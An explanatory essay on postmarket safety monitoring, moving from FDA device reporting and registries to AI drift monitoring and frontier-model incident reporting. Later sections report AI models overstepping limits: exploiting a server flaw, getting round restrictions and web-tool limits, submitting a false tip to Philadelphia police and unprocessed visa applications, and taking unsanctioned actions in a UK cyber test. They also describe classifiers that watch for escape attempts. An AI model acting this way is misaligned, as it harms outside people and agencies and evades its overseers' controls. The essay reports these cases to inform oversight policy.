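The FDA has relied heavily on passive reporting. *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says the FDA recognizes that this method is inadequate because reports are often missing, late or incomplete.

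### From the bedside to the FDA's database

Suppose a hospital's infusion pump gives a patient too much sedative. He almost stops breathing, and the staff revive him. The event reaches MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, only if people complete five steps:

1. A nurse or doctor suspects the pump. Illness and a correct dose of sedative can also slow a patient's breathing, so the staff may never check it.
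2. Someone enters the event in the hospital's incident system. CEPR's *FDA fails to protect Americans from medical device industry* cites a 2012 federal report that put the share of adverse events captured at about 14%. That figure covers harm of all kinds, including harm that had nothing to do with a device.
3. The hospital tells the manufacturer. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives it ten working days to report a serious injury. The hospital has to notify the FDA as well only if the patient dies, or instead if it doesn't know who made the pump.
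4. The manufacturer evaluates the complaint and decides that the law requires a report.
5. The manufacturer sends the FDA an accurate report, normally within 30 days.

If each step succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others, only about 8% of such events reach the database.

If a nurse had caught the wrong dose before it hurt anyone, the hospital would not have had to report the malfunction. Doctors' offices are exempt from the hospital rules, and patients at home may report a problem but don't have to. In the 1980s, GAO's *Medical Devices* found that hospitals passed on 83% of their reports of device problems by word of mouth, with no formal record.

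Reports that do arrive are often late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. The FDA received 71% of them within the 30-day limit, 4.5% after one to six months and 9.1% after more than six months. The remaining 15.5% had missing or impossible dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* put the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, but that counts reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were definitely late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

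Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. A report may be late because a company found missed events while reviewing old records, or because it kept quiet about events it knew of. An investigation by the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica, cited by MedTech Dive, found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about its breathing machines before it notified the FDA.

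For years, the FDA also let some companies send it quarterly summary spreadsheets instead of individual reports. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017, and that the public couldn't see these reports. In 2019, the FDA announced that it was ending this program. But *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* which found that the agency had kept allowing summary reports through exemptions it never published, and that companies were using them more.

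In that study, 57% of the summary reports described an event "without identified device or use problem", and 38% gave too little information about what had gone wrong with the device. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. An FDA spokeswoman had earlier defended summaries as a more efficient way to review events. That makes sense when a company keeps reporting the same well-understood fault. But a summary of many events has little room for the details about each patient that an analyst needs to find a subgroup failure.

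### What a count of reports can hide

The FDA sees only the number of reports, which depends on both how often a device fails and how often people report a failure. If *N* devices are in use, a fraction *f* of them fail, and people report a fraction *r* of those failures, the expected number of reports is *N × f × r*.

Suppose 50 reports come in about a device with 100,000 units in use. If people report one failure in ten, there were 500 failures, a rate of 0.5%. If they report one in a hundred, there were 5,000, a rate of 5%. The same 50 reports could therefore describe a device that a hospital might keep using or one that it might throw out.

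The FDA often doesn't know how many times a device has been used. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, an analysis of reports in the FDA's MAUDE database about devices that treat abnormal heart rhythms, notes that the database doesn't record how many procedures doctors have performed, so the reports can't show which catheter is safest. A catheter may have more reports because it has been on sale longer, because more doctors use it or because its manufacturer is more conscientious about reporting.

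Failures concentrated in a subgroup are even harder to detect. Suppose 100,000 people use a device that fails for 3% of a group making up 10% of users, and for 1% of everyone else. The group has 300 failures and everyone else has 900, so the overall rate is 1.2%. If staff report one failure in ten, the FDA receives 120 reports instead of the 100 it would get if the device worked equally well for everyone. But it would also receive 120 reports if the device did work equally well for everyone and staff reported 12% of failures instead of 10%.

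Recording each patient's group would help, because 30 of the 120 reports would come from a tenth of the users. But this works only if failures in the group are as likely to be reported as other failures. If they are a third as likely, perhaps because more of these patients use the device at home or don't speak the language of the complaint form, only 10 reports come from the group. The FDA then receives 100 reports in total, a tenth of them from the group, as it would for a device with no subgroup failure.

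### Why oximeter errors rarely led to reports

People report wrong readings when they can recognize them. In reports received between April and August 2026, the code for incorrect or imprecise readings appeared 156,996 times, the second-highest count for any code, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. Someone who doubts a glucose sensor can prick a finger and compare, but someone using a pulse oximeter usually has nothing to compare it with. A reading that is too high on dark skin looks like any other, because the device still lights up, follows the pulse and shows a plausible number.

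Even a blood test at the same moment wouldn't usually identify the fault. Oximeter readings scatter by a couple of points for everyone, so a single reading two points above the blood value is unremarkable. The error shows up only across many patients. If individual readings have a spread of 2 points and dark skin raises them by 1 point on average, it takes about 63 patients in each of two skin-tone groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no nurse collects that much data on a ward.

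The reporting rules don't help much in catching subgroup failures, because they cover deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. An oximeter that meets its accuracy limit hasn't obviously malfunctioned. If a falsely high reading delays treatment and the patient dies of pneumonia, the staff will reasonably regard pneumonia as the cause of death. Filing every required report on time would not have revealed the oximeter's role.

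The larger group of patients in the 2020 Michigan letter received care in 2014 and 2015, so an analyst could have used their hospital records to run much the same comparison years earlier.

### What registries add

A registry avoids MAUDE's main weakness because it also counts the patients who are doing well. If surgeons have implanted 1,000 hips of one model and 30 have needed revision, the rate is 3%, and the registry can compare it with the rates for other models over the same period. This is how Australia's joint registry identified the problem with DePuy's ASR hips well before the worldwide recall. GAO reports that Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, has used registries and health records to identify devices with higher revision rates than expected.

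A registry can also find a subgroup failure if it records the characteristics that define the subgroup, because the failure is easier to detect when those patients are analyzed separately. Suppose 3% of those 1,000 hips should need revision, but the rate is 9% in a group of 100 patients. Across all 1,000 hips, there would be about 36 revisions instead of 30, and chance alone would produce a total that high about one time in six. Within the group, there would be about nine revisions instead of three, and chance alone would produce a total that high only about one time in 250.

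This depends on knowing which characteristic to record. It also helps that a revision is hard to miss, because it requires another operation. An oximeter error leads to no such event, so a registry that listed only oximeter users and their illnesses would probably not have found the skin-tone error. It would also have needed paired blood values and skin measurements.

Registries also do not assign devices at random. If surgeons choose one implant for younger, more active patients, it may wear out faster even if it is just as good as the others. Analysts can adjust for age and other recorded differences, but not for unrecorded ones. Registries vary in how completely they follow patients, which makes their results hard to combine.

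Europe may soon depend more on registries. *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* warns that proposed changes to European Union law would let manufacturers of high-risk devices rely more on data from similar products. Some new implants could then reach patients without any clinical evidence of their own, and surgeons choosing among them might have no evidence except registries and published studies. This would be a poor use of registries, because they can detect a bad implant only after people have received it.

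### Required studies and what recalls reveal

When the FDA approves a high-risk device, it can require the manufacturer to keep studying it. Such a study can recruit enough people from an important subgroup and measure the right outcome, so it is the best of these methods for answering a specific question someone has already thought to ask. It is also slow. MedPath's *Little pre and postmarket testing for most recalled CV devices* reports on research into heart and blood vessel devices with Class I recalls. Twenty of the devices were recalled before the manufacturer finished the required study.

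The FDA can also order a study of some devices already on sale, under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. But *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) notes that the agency considers this authority limited and has said it lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

Serious problems often emerge after the original trials have ended. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 PMA devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 (35.2%) had had a serious recall, and 20 (10.4%) at least one Class I recall. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, but the main trials behind the approvals had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months.

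The researchers looked for features that could have predicted the recalls and found few. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) gives the main ones. Serious recalls affected 46.7% of devices that support or sustain life, compared with 30.1% of the others. They were also more common among devices for which the FDA had required a post-approval study (40.0%, compared with 22.6% of the others). Riskier products and closer follow-up probably explain this, as with the high recall rate of PMA devices in general.

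Mooghali and colleagues conclude that premarket evaluation alone is a limited guide to later safety. Limits on trial size and length support this conclusion. A trial of 300 patients has only about a 26% chance of including even one case of a problem that affects one patient in 1,000, and a six-month trial cannot show how an implant wears after three years.

Another possible explanation is that the premarket studies were too short and too similar for their quality to make a visible difference. If most trials last less than a year, comparing them can't show whether a three-year trial would have caught more faults. The sample was also small. If a feature split the 193 devices into equal halves with true recall rates of 30% and 40%, the chance of finding a significant difference would have been only about 31%.

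Two findings support this second explanation. Craven reports that 71.7% of the recalls had causes that arose before the device went on sale, most often in its design. These faults existed when the companies were testing, but a clinical trial might still have missed them. Study design also seemed to matter. Class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose pivotal study had no control group, 12.4% of those compared with patients from another time and 6.3% of those with a control group treated over the same period. Only 20 devices had Class I recalls, and the researchers tested many features, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

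The study is therefore good evidence that the usual premarket trial doesn't predict recalls well, but much weaker evidence that better trials wouldn't. Under either explanation, someone needs to keep monitoring devices after approval. Longer trials with control groups would also help, but only if the second explanation is right.

### Searching health records

In active monitoring, analysts look for problems without waiting for complaints. They might search millions of records for patients who had a certain device and count how many needed a second operation or returned to the hospital. In 2012 Congress told the FDA to set up such a system for devices. The FDA funded a coordinating center in 2016, and the center had a working data network by 2021. The agency planned to begin monitoring two products by December 2024: duodenoscopes, which are flexible tubes for examining the small intestine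 and have a history of spreading infections, and robotic devices for removing gallbladders. GAO found that the agency wanted data on at least 10 million patients but had signed up only one data partner for this work by April 2024.

Progress has been slow partly because health records often don't name the device. Since 2013 the FDA has been phasing in a rule that most devices carry a unique device identifier, a code that gives the manufacturer, the model and often the production lot. But the agency can't make a hospital copy the code into a patient's record or an insurance claim. Federal certification requires record software to have a field for the codes of implants but not of other devices, and staff can leave it blank. GAO cites pilot projects that took much longer to find the right patients without the codes, and some had trouble finding enough patients to continue. The hospital studies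 of oximeters had the same problem.

Active monitoring costs little compared with the harm it could prevent, but it still needs funding. FDA officials put the cost at $8 million a year and planned to contribute $5 million from existing funds. Each data partner would cost $600,000 to $1 million a year, so $8 million would pay for eight to 13 partners if the FDA spent it on nothing else. The budget also leaves out hospitals' costs, such as the time staff spend scanning codes.

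To protect privacy, the network leaves patients' records with each hospital, which runs the analysis and shares only totals. This is sensible, but it can hide small groups. Suppose each of 50 hospitals has four patients with dark skin, weak circulation and a missed case of low oxygen. If hospitals withhold any count below ten so that nobody can identify a patient, analysts lose all 200 cases. The hospitals could combine encrypted counts before anyone sees them, but they would have to agree on the categories in advance, and most records don't include skin tone.

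The false-alarm problem in subgroup testing is worse after sale because analysts can check so many devices and groups. Suppose they examine 1,000 combinations of device and subgroup, ten of which have a real problem. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching each real problem, they would expect eight correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

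A false alarm could lead a surgeon to remove a good implant or a hospital to switch to a worse one. Analysts should therefore investigate an alarm by looking at records from other hospitals and checking whether sicker patients or a change in billing codes could explain the pattern. A recall would normally need stronger evidence than the alarm itself.

### Monitoring AI devices for drift

An AI device can get worse without breaking, because its surroundings change. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of change:

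- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients.
- **Label shift:** the condition becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons.
- **Concept drift:** the same inputs come to mean something different, for example because new guidelines change how doctors diagnose a disease.

Few companies seem prepared for this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA. Some companies may monitor their products without such a plan, but incident reports are a poor substitute. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for the 903 AI devices in their recall study. They found no matching reports or notices for 826 devices, but companies had recalled 22 of these, about half of all the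 recalled devices. The researchers matched reports by product and company name, so they may have missed some. Even so, an absence of reports was not good evidence that a product had no problems.

Dolin and colleagues propose monitoring in two stages. A hospital first tests whether recent data differ from the data it had before deployment. If they do, it looks for statistically convincing evidence that the model's performance has dropped from its pre-deployment level by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The second test is needed because a new scanner can change every image without making the model less accurate.

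Here too, the average can hide a decline in one subgroup. Suppose a model used to find 90% of tumors and the test tolerates a drop of 3 points. If the model now finds only 70% in a group that accounts for a tenth of the tumors, and its performance elsewhere is unchanged, the overall figure falls to 88% and the model passes. The proposal therefore includes a further test of whether errors are concentrated in particular groups, though Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that reliably identifying the affected groups is still an open problem.

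The hospital can also miss a slow decline if it judges each month separately. One remedy is a CUSUM chart, which adds up small excesses over time. Suppose a model normally makes ten errors a month. The hospital allows 12, adds any excess to a running total, subtracts any shortfall without letting the total drop below zero, and investigates when the total passes 8. If the monthly errors are 11, 13, 14, 15 and 16, the total is 0, 1, 3, 6 and then 10, so the hospital investigates in the fifth month. An alarm set at 17 errors in any one month would not have gone off.

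All of this depends on the hospital knowing which outputs were errors, and often it doesn't. If a model marks a scan as clear and the doctor agrees, the patient may have no further tests, so a missed tumor can go undetected for months. The hospital could ask specialists to reread a sample of scans. About 25 confirmed tumors from the affected group would give it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70% in the share of tumors the model finds. But if one scan in 200 contains a tumor, the specialists would have to read about 5,000 of the group's scans to find that many.

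Coleman and Pencina, writing for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, want to limit the burden by monitoring only AI devices that have unpredictable outputs and could seriously harm patients. Some devices that adapt over time would be retested on the manufacturer's original test data at gradually longer intervals. For devices whose outputs inherently vary, hospitals would collect evidence of errors in use and share the totals. Concentrating on the riskiest products makes sense when the FDA has so few resources. However, repeating the original test shows only whether the device has changed. An unchanged device will pass again even if the hospital's patients have changed or the original data included too few people from some group. The proposal would also leave devices with predictable outputs unmonitored, although they can be consistently wrong about one group.

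The FDA has started to look for a practical way to evaluate AI devices in real use. On November 18, 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, announced that the agency had given ECRI a contract to help develop one. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which would measure performance over time where clinicians use the devices. Schabacker didn't give a timetable, a contract value or the names of any hospitals, and it is too early to tell whether the framework will measure performance in subgroups.

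ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun receiving reports. The network will have the usual weaknesses of passive reporting, but it can pass on news of a vivid failure faster than performance can be measured across hospitals. Schabacker warned that requiring a clinician to check an AI device's output offers little protection if the check is only a brief glance at an X-ray, and said hospitals should find out how often their reviewers catch serious errors. Hospitals also need to decide, before something goes wrong, who can stop the use of a device, because an alarm does little good if nobody on duty is allowed to act on it.

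## Monitoring frontier models after release

A hospital that monitors an AI device often has to assemble the data itself. The developer of a frontier model starts with much more, because most people use the model on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and those servers can record every request and answer. But records help only if someone searches them, reports what they find and has the power to act on it. A monitoring regime needs six elements:

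| Element | What exists as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | Legal definitions in the EU, California and New York, mostly covering severe harm |
| A count of uses | Developers have one for models they host, but rarely publish it by type of use |
| Data on who and what was affected | Detailed logs of what the model did, but little about the people involved |
| A detection method | Automated searches and real-time blocking, mostly designed and run by the developers |
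| A deadline for reporting | 24 hours to 15 days, usually starting when the developer discovers the incident |
| Authority to withdraw the model | Developers can act at once. The European Commission has explicit powers, and the US government has used export controls |

Developers have no common standard for putting these together. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring and reporting out of their survey of open problems in AI risk management to keep it manageable.

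Calculating an incident rate requires a count of uses, which device regulators often lack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of AISI's security test. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The rate applies only to that test, in which the model had internet access and no cyber safeguards, but it is far more informative than the number of incidents alone. Developers could calculate similar rates for ordinary use, but no law discussed below requires them to publish the number of uses.

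### What developers must report by law

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers of very large models to report serious incidents to a government office. The number of operations used in training determines which models are covered.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue |
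| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law | Injury or death from loss of control or from tampering with or stealing a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Closely modeled on California's list |
| How fast | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
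| What becomes public | No routine publication of incident reports | Anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027 | Annual report by a new state office |
| In force | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the voluntary code sets specific deadlines. A developer that follows the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It has ten days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm.

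California sets a much higher threshold for most kinds of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed one person, the developer would probably not have to report it to California, but might have to report it to the EU, where one death is enough to meet the harm threshold.

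A subgroup failure would be even less likely to trigger a report. If a model gave Spanish speakers the wrong voting deadline twice as often as it did English speakers, the California and New York definitions wouldn't apply, because nobody would have been injured. The EU definition might, but only if the errors violated a law protecting fundamental rights. US device makers have a somewhat broader duty, because they must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. California's category for deceptive models is similar, but it covers only deception that undermines the developer's controls, substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

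Outsiders will learn little from any of these reports. An anonymized annual summary can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but a hospital choosing between two models needs to know which company had them.

In December 2025, the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and calling for a proposal that Congress override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless Congress overrides the law or a court blocks it. SB 53 lets California accept a comparable federal reporting requirement in place of its own.

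### The White House accord

Federal officials have meanwhile set expectations of their own without a statute. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

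- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

These steps are useful, but the first date is only for hiring an auditor, and as Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too critical. The audits' usefulness will depend largely on whether auditors can search the logs themselves or see only what the company selects.

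The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a series of cases in which models had done so.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

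One form went to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips. Claude filled out the form to suggest that it might have information about a murder listed there. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and the federal task force's statement give the dates:

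| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers the incidents | About 65–74 |
| October 7 | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police would probably never have found out on their own. Their website had marked the tip as spam and not forwarded it, and they found it only after Anthropic told them. The State Department was in a similar position. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public form, and that the department hadn't processed any of them. An agency that receives a false form can't easily tell whether a person or an AI sent it. A system that relies on complaints from victims would therefore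 have missed these cases, much as device reporting missed the errors of pulse oximeters.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, which fits the available evidence. But this was partly luck, because it depended on a spam filter and on applications nobody had processed. If a detective had received the tip, he might have spent days on it or contacted the victim's family.

The three reporting laws would have made little difference. Nobody died or was hurt, no infrastructure failed, and there is no sign that Claude was trying to deceive Anthropic. Even if the tip had been reportable, the deadline would have run only from when Anthropic learned of it. New York's 72-hour deadline would have moved the notice from day 81 to between day 68 and day 77. Most of the delay came before discovery, so faster detection would have helped much more than a shorter deadline.

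The White House task force responded with a broader demand, saying AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and calling this "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement doesn't explain how the government would enforce the duty or what the penalties would be. It also doesn't define an incident. If every odd action counts, companies will send the government too many trivial reports. If each company decides for itself what counts, the ones with the loosest standards will look the safest. A workable rule would cover any unauthorized action that reaches an outside person or system, and would require a short form for minor cases and a full investigation for serious ones.

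### Monitoring has to start before release

The tip came from Anthropic's own work with the model, not from a customer. Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 about nine months earlier, but other incidents involved models it had not yet released. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's system in January 2026. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Unlike a hip implant trial, which can injure only the people who enroll, a test of an AI model with internet access can affect people who don't know the test is taking place. Monitoring therefore needs to start when the model gets that access.

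The conditions also favored detection. Anthropic had designed the Philadelphia task, could keep complete logs and had no customer's privacy to protect, yet it took about ten weeks to find the problem. Detection could take longer in customers' use, where the same action might be what the user wanted. But a company may watch its public products more closely than its internal experiments, so the ten weeks aren't an estimate of how long detection would take in a public product.

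Anthropic's first search for cases of unauthorized access missed the January incident. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases, which it disclosed on July 30. To save time, it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked some. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and then found the January case. This is a good argument for outside auditors, because having to hand over the data led staff to find the error before METR had drawn any conclusions.

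Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work, so only an automated review was realistic. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

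Finding four out of four is encouraging but doesn't prove much. A method that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, since they came from security tests built by the same outside partner, so the search could be poor at finding other kinds of incidents. Testers can better measure its detection rate by planting a few hundred varied, artificial incidents in the logs and counting how many the search finds.

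Anthropic has also tried to stop incidents as they happen. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, an automated program that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be working with web pages, so a classifier looking for *unexpected* access might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that after the October cases, Anthropic simply cut off live web access for all internal evaluations. This prevents similar accidents, but tests on copies of websites may reveal less about how the model behaves on real ones.

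### What developers can and can't see

The log for a hosted model can contain the user's messages, the model's answers, the tools it used and the exact version that was running, which hospital records often lack for devices. A developer can search months of logs for a newly discovered problem, fix it with a new instruction or safeguard, and deliver the fix to every user within hours.

Staff can learn from private conversations without reading them. In Anthropic's Clio system, introduced in 2024, an AI model summarizes each conversation without identifying details, and an algorithm groups similar summaries. Analysts see descriptions only of groups above a minimum size. This works well for finding common uses that nobody expected, but it is much worse for finding rare failures because the minimum size hides small groups, as it can in pooled hospital data.

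The developer's logs also have gaps. Some business customers have agreements that the developer won't keep their data. Others reach the model through a cloud company or a product with its own users, so the developer may see a request from a health app but not know whether a doctor or a patient typed it.

Even a complete log doesn't record what happens after the conversation. If a model tells a man with chest pain to rest and he has a heart attack that night, the log may end with him thanking the model. The developer can't distinguish this from a good answer by how satisfied he seemed, as OpenAI learned from the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

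Developers also usually don't know which groups their users belong to. Language is an exception because it is visible in the text, so a developer could compare error rates in Spanish and English every day. Age, disability and income are harder to determine. Guessing them from a person's writing would be unreliable and intrusive, and collecting them from everyone would create a database that thieves would want to steal.

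A volunteer panel could fill part of this gap. Users would agree to share a few characteristics and, a week after a medical or legal conversation, to answer a question such as whether a professional had later disagreed with the model. If bad outcomes occurred in 5% of one group and 10% of another, a panel with about 430 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Volunteers differ from other users, and people who were badly harmed might not reply, but a panel would still provide evidence that the logs don't contain.

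A developer that releases a model's weights can see almost nothing of how people use it. People can run the downloaded model on their own computers and remove its safeguards without ever contacting the developer. The developer can count downloads from its own page, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

### Recalling a device and withdrawing a model

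Rost rates the FDA's accountability system as strong, partly because the agency can issue recalls, require new labeling and withdraw a device's authorization. But a recall can't undo everything. DePuy could stop selling its ASR hips immediately, but the implants already in patients could come out only through another operation. AI models differ greatly in this respect, depending on how the developer released them:

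| | Medical device | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the product is | With hospitals and patients | On servers the developer or its partners control | On any computer with a copy |
| How the maker stops its use | Notices, repairs and removals | Switches it off | Stops offering downloads, but copies remain |
| Whom the maker can contact | Buyers, if the records are good | Account holders | Few of the users |
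| Main cost of stopping | Lost treatment, sometimes surgery | All users lose the model at once | Little effect on people who have copies |

The US government has already forced the withdrawal of hosted models. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary review of the most capable models but gave the government no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls to do this on June 12, and the models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

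The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. It probably couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, another consequence of knowing little about them. The company said the potential security issue that concerned the government didn't warrant these steps. Winnipeg Free Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity specialists also objected. They argued that the Mythos models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", so the order took a tool away from defenders while adversaries kept advancing.

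The specialists' argument is reasonable if many models share the ability, because withdrawing one model then removes little of the danger. It would be much weaker if one model had a defect that the others lacked. The public had too little information to judge which was the case. The June action shows that the government can quickly get a hosted model withdrawn, but this lack of information makes it a poor example of monitoring. In a better process, the government would state the evidence, the legal standard and what the company must do to bring the model back.

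Withdrawal can also be partial. A developer can turn off one tool, tighten a safeguard or return users to the previous version, just as some recalls correct a device rather than remove it. Hospitals and software companies that depend on a model need a version to fall back on, because a sudden shutdown can also cause harm. Developers should therefore keep the last well-tested version ready to run.

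Developers can't withdraw a model once they have released its weights. They can publish a warning and a corrected version, and hosting sites can remove the old file, but people who want the flawed version can keep using and sharing it. Released weights do help safety research, because outside testers can examine the same version for years without the developer's permission. But developers can't fix the problems testers find in copies people already have, so they need stronger evidence before releasing weights than before offering the same model as a hosted service.

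### Retesting, shared databases and time-limited release

Retesting a model after release can catch changes that come from new instructions, tools or safeguards. The EU code already calls for developers to update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. More frequent testing takes a manageable amount of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 conversations before the change and 2,300 after it. Testing ten important groups this way takes 23,000 conversations per round. If AI graders handle most of them and experts review a random 2% for ten minutes each, the experts need about 77 hours per round.

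Tests repeated after release are hard to keep informative, because a model may recognize a test it has seen before and a fixed set of questions won't reflect new kinds of use. Testers should keep some questions the same to measure change and, with users' permission, draw others from recent conversations. The fixed questions have to stay secret, so outsiders would need an auditor to confirm that those questions are fair.

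Shared incident databases would let companies learn from one another's failures. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a public one, but its entries can lack detail. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists three affected organizations and dates the incidents to between April and July. Anthropic's September report added a fourth incident, from January. A database that relies on public accounts can include only what companies have found and disclosed.

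Companies have two good reasons to hesitate before sharing more: security and the risk that honest companies will look worse. Anthropic didn't name the organizations in its October report, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Honest companies may look worse because a developer that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none. Companies could partly solve both problems by sending the full details to a regulator in confidence and publishing what isn't sensitive right away, including the model version, when the action happened and was discovered, the number of similar tasks and how many transcripts they searched. Readers could then compare incident rates and how much each company had searched.

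Privacy is the most serious objection to monitoring. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and a government could misuse a system built to find dangerous conversations. Deleting logs quickly protects users, but it also destroys evidence. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it could not have found the January incident in August or the Philadelphia tip in late September. A sensible compromise is to keep logs of internal tests for at least a year, since they contain little private information about customers, and to delete ordinary conversations much sooner. Regulators should normally receive totals and individual incident reports rather than the conversations.

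A time-limited release would go further. The developer would offer a model for a set period or to a limited number of users, and the monitoring results would determine whether to extend the release. Anthropic did something related when it released Fable 5 widely but tightly limited access to the more advanced Mythos 5. Suppose a model completes one million tasks without a detected serious incident. If monitoring catches every incident, the true rate is probably below three per million. If it catches only half, the limit rises to about six per million, which would still allow up to about 600 incidents in the next 100 million tasks. An early release can therefore rule out common failures but not rare ones, and even that depends on how reliably monitoring detects incidents.

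Expiry dates also have drawbacks. When a model's release expires, a company that built its software around the model may have to rebuild the software, and the replacement model may be less familiar and no safer. If regulators always grant extensions, the process becomes a formality. It would make more sense to extend a release automatically when the developer meets conditions set in advance, and to hold a full review only when the developer doesn't meet them.

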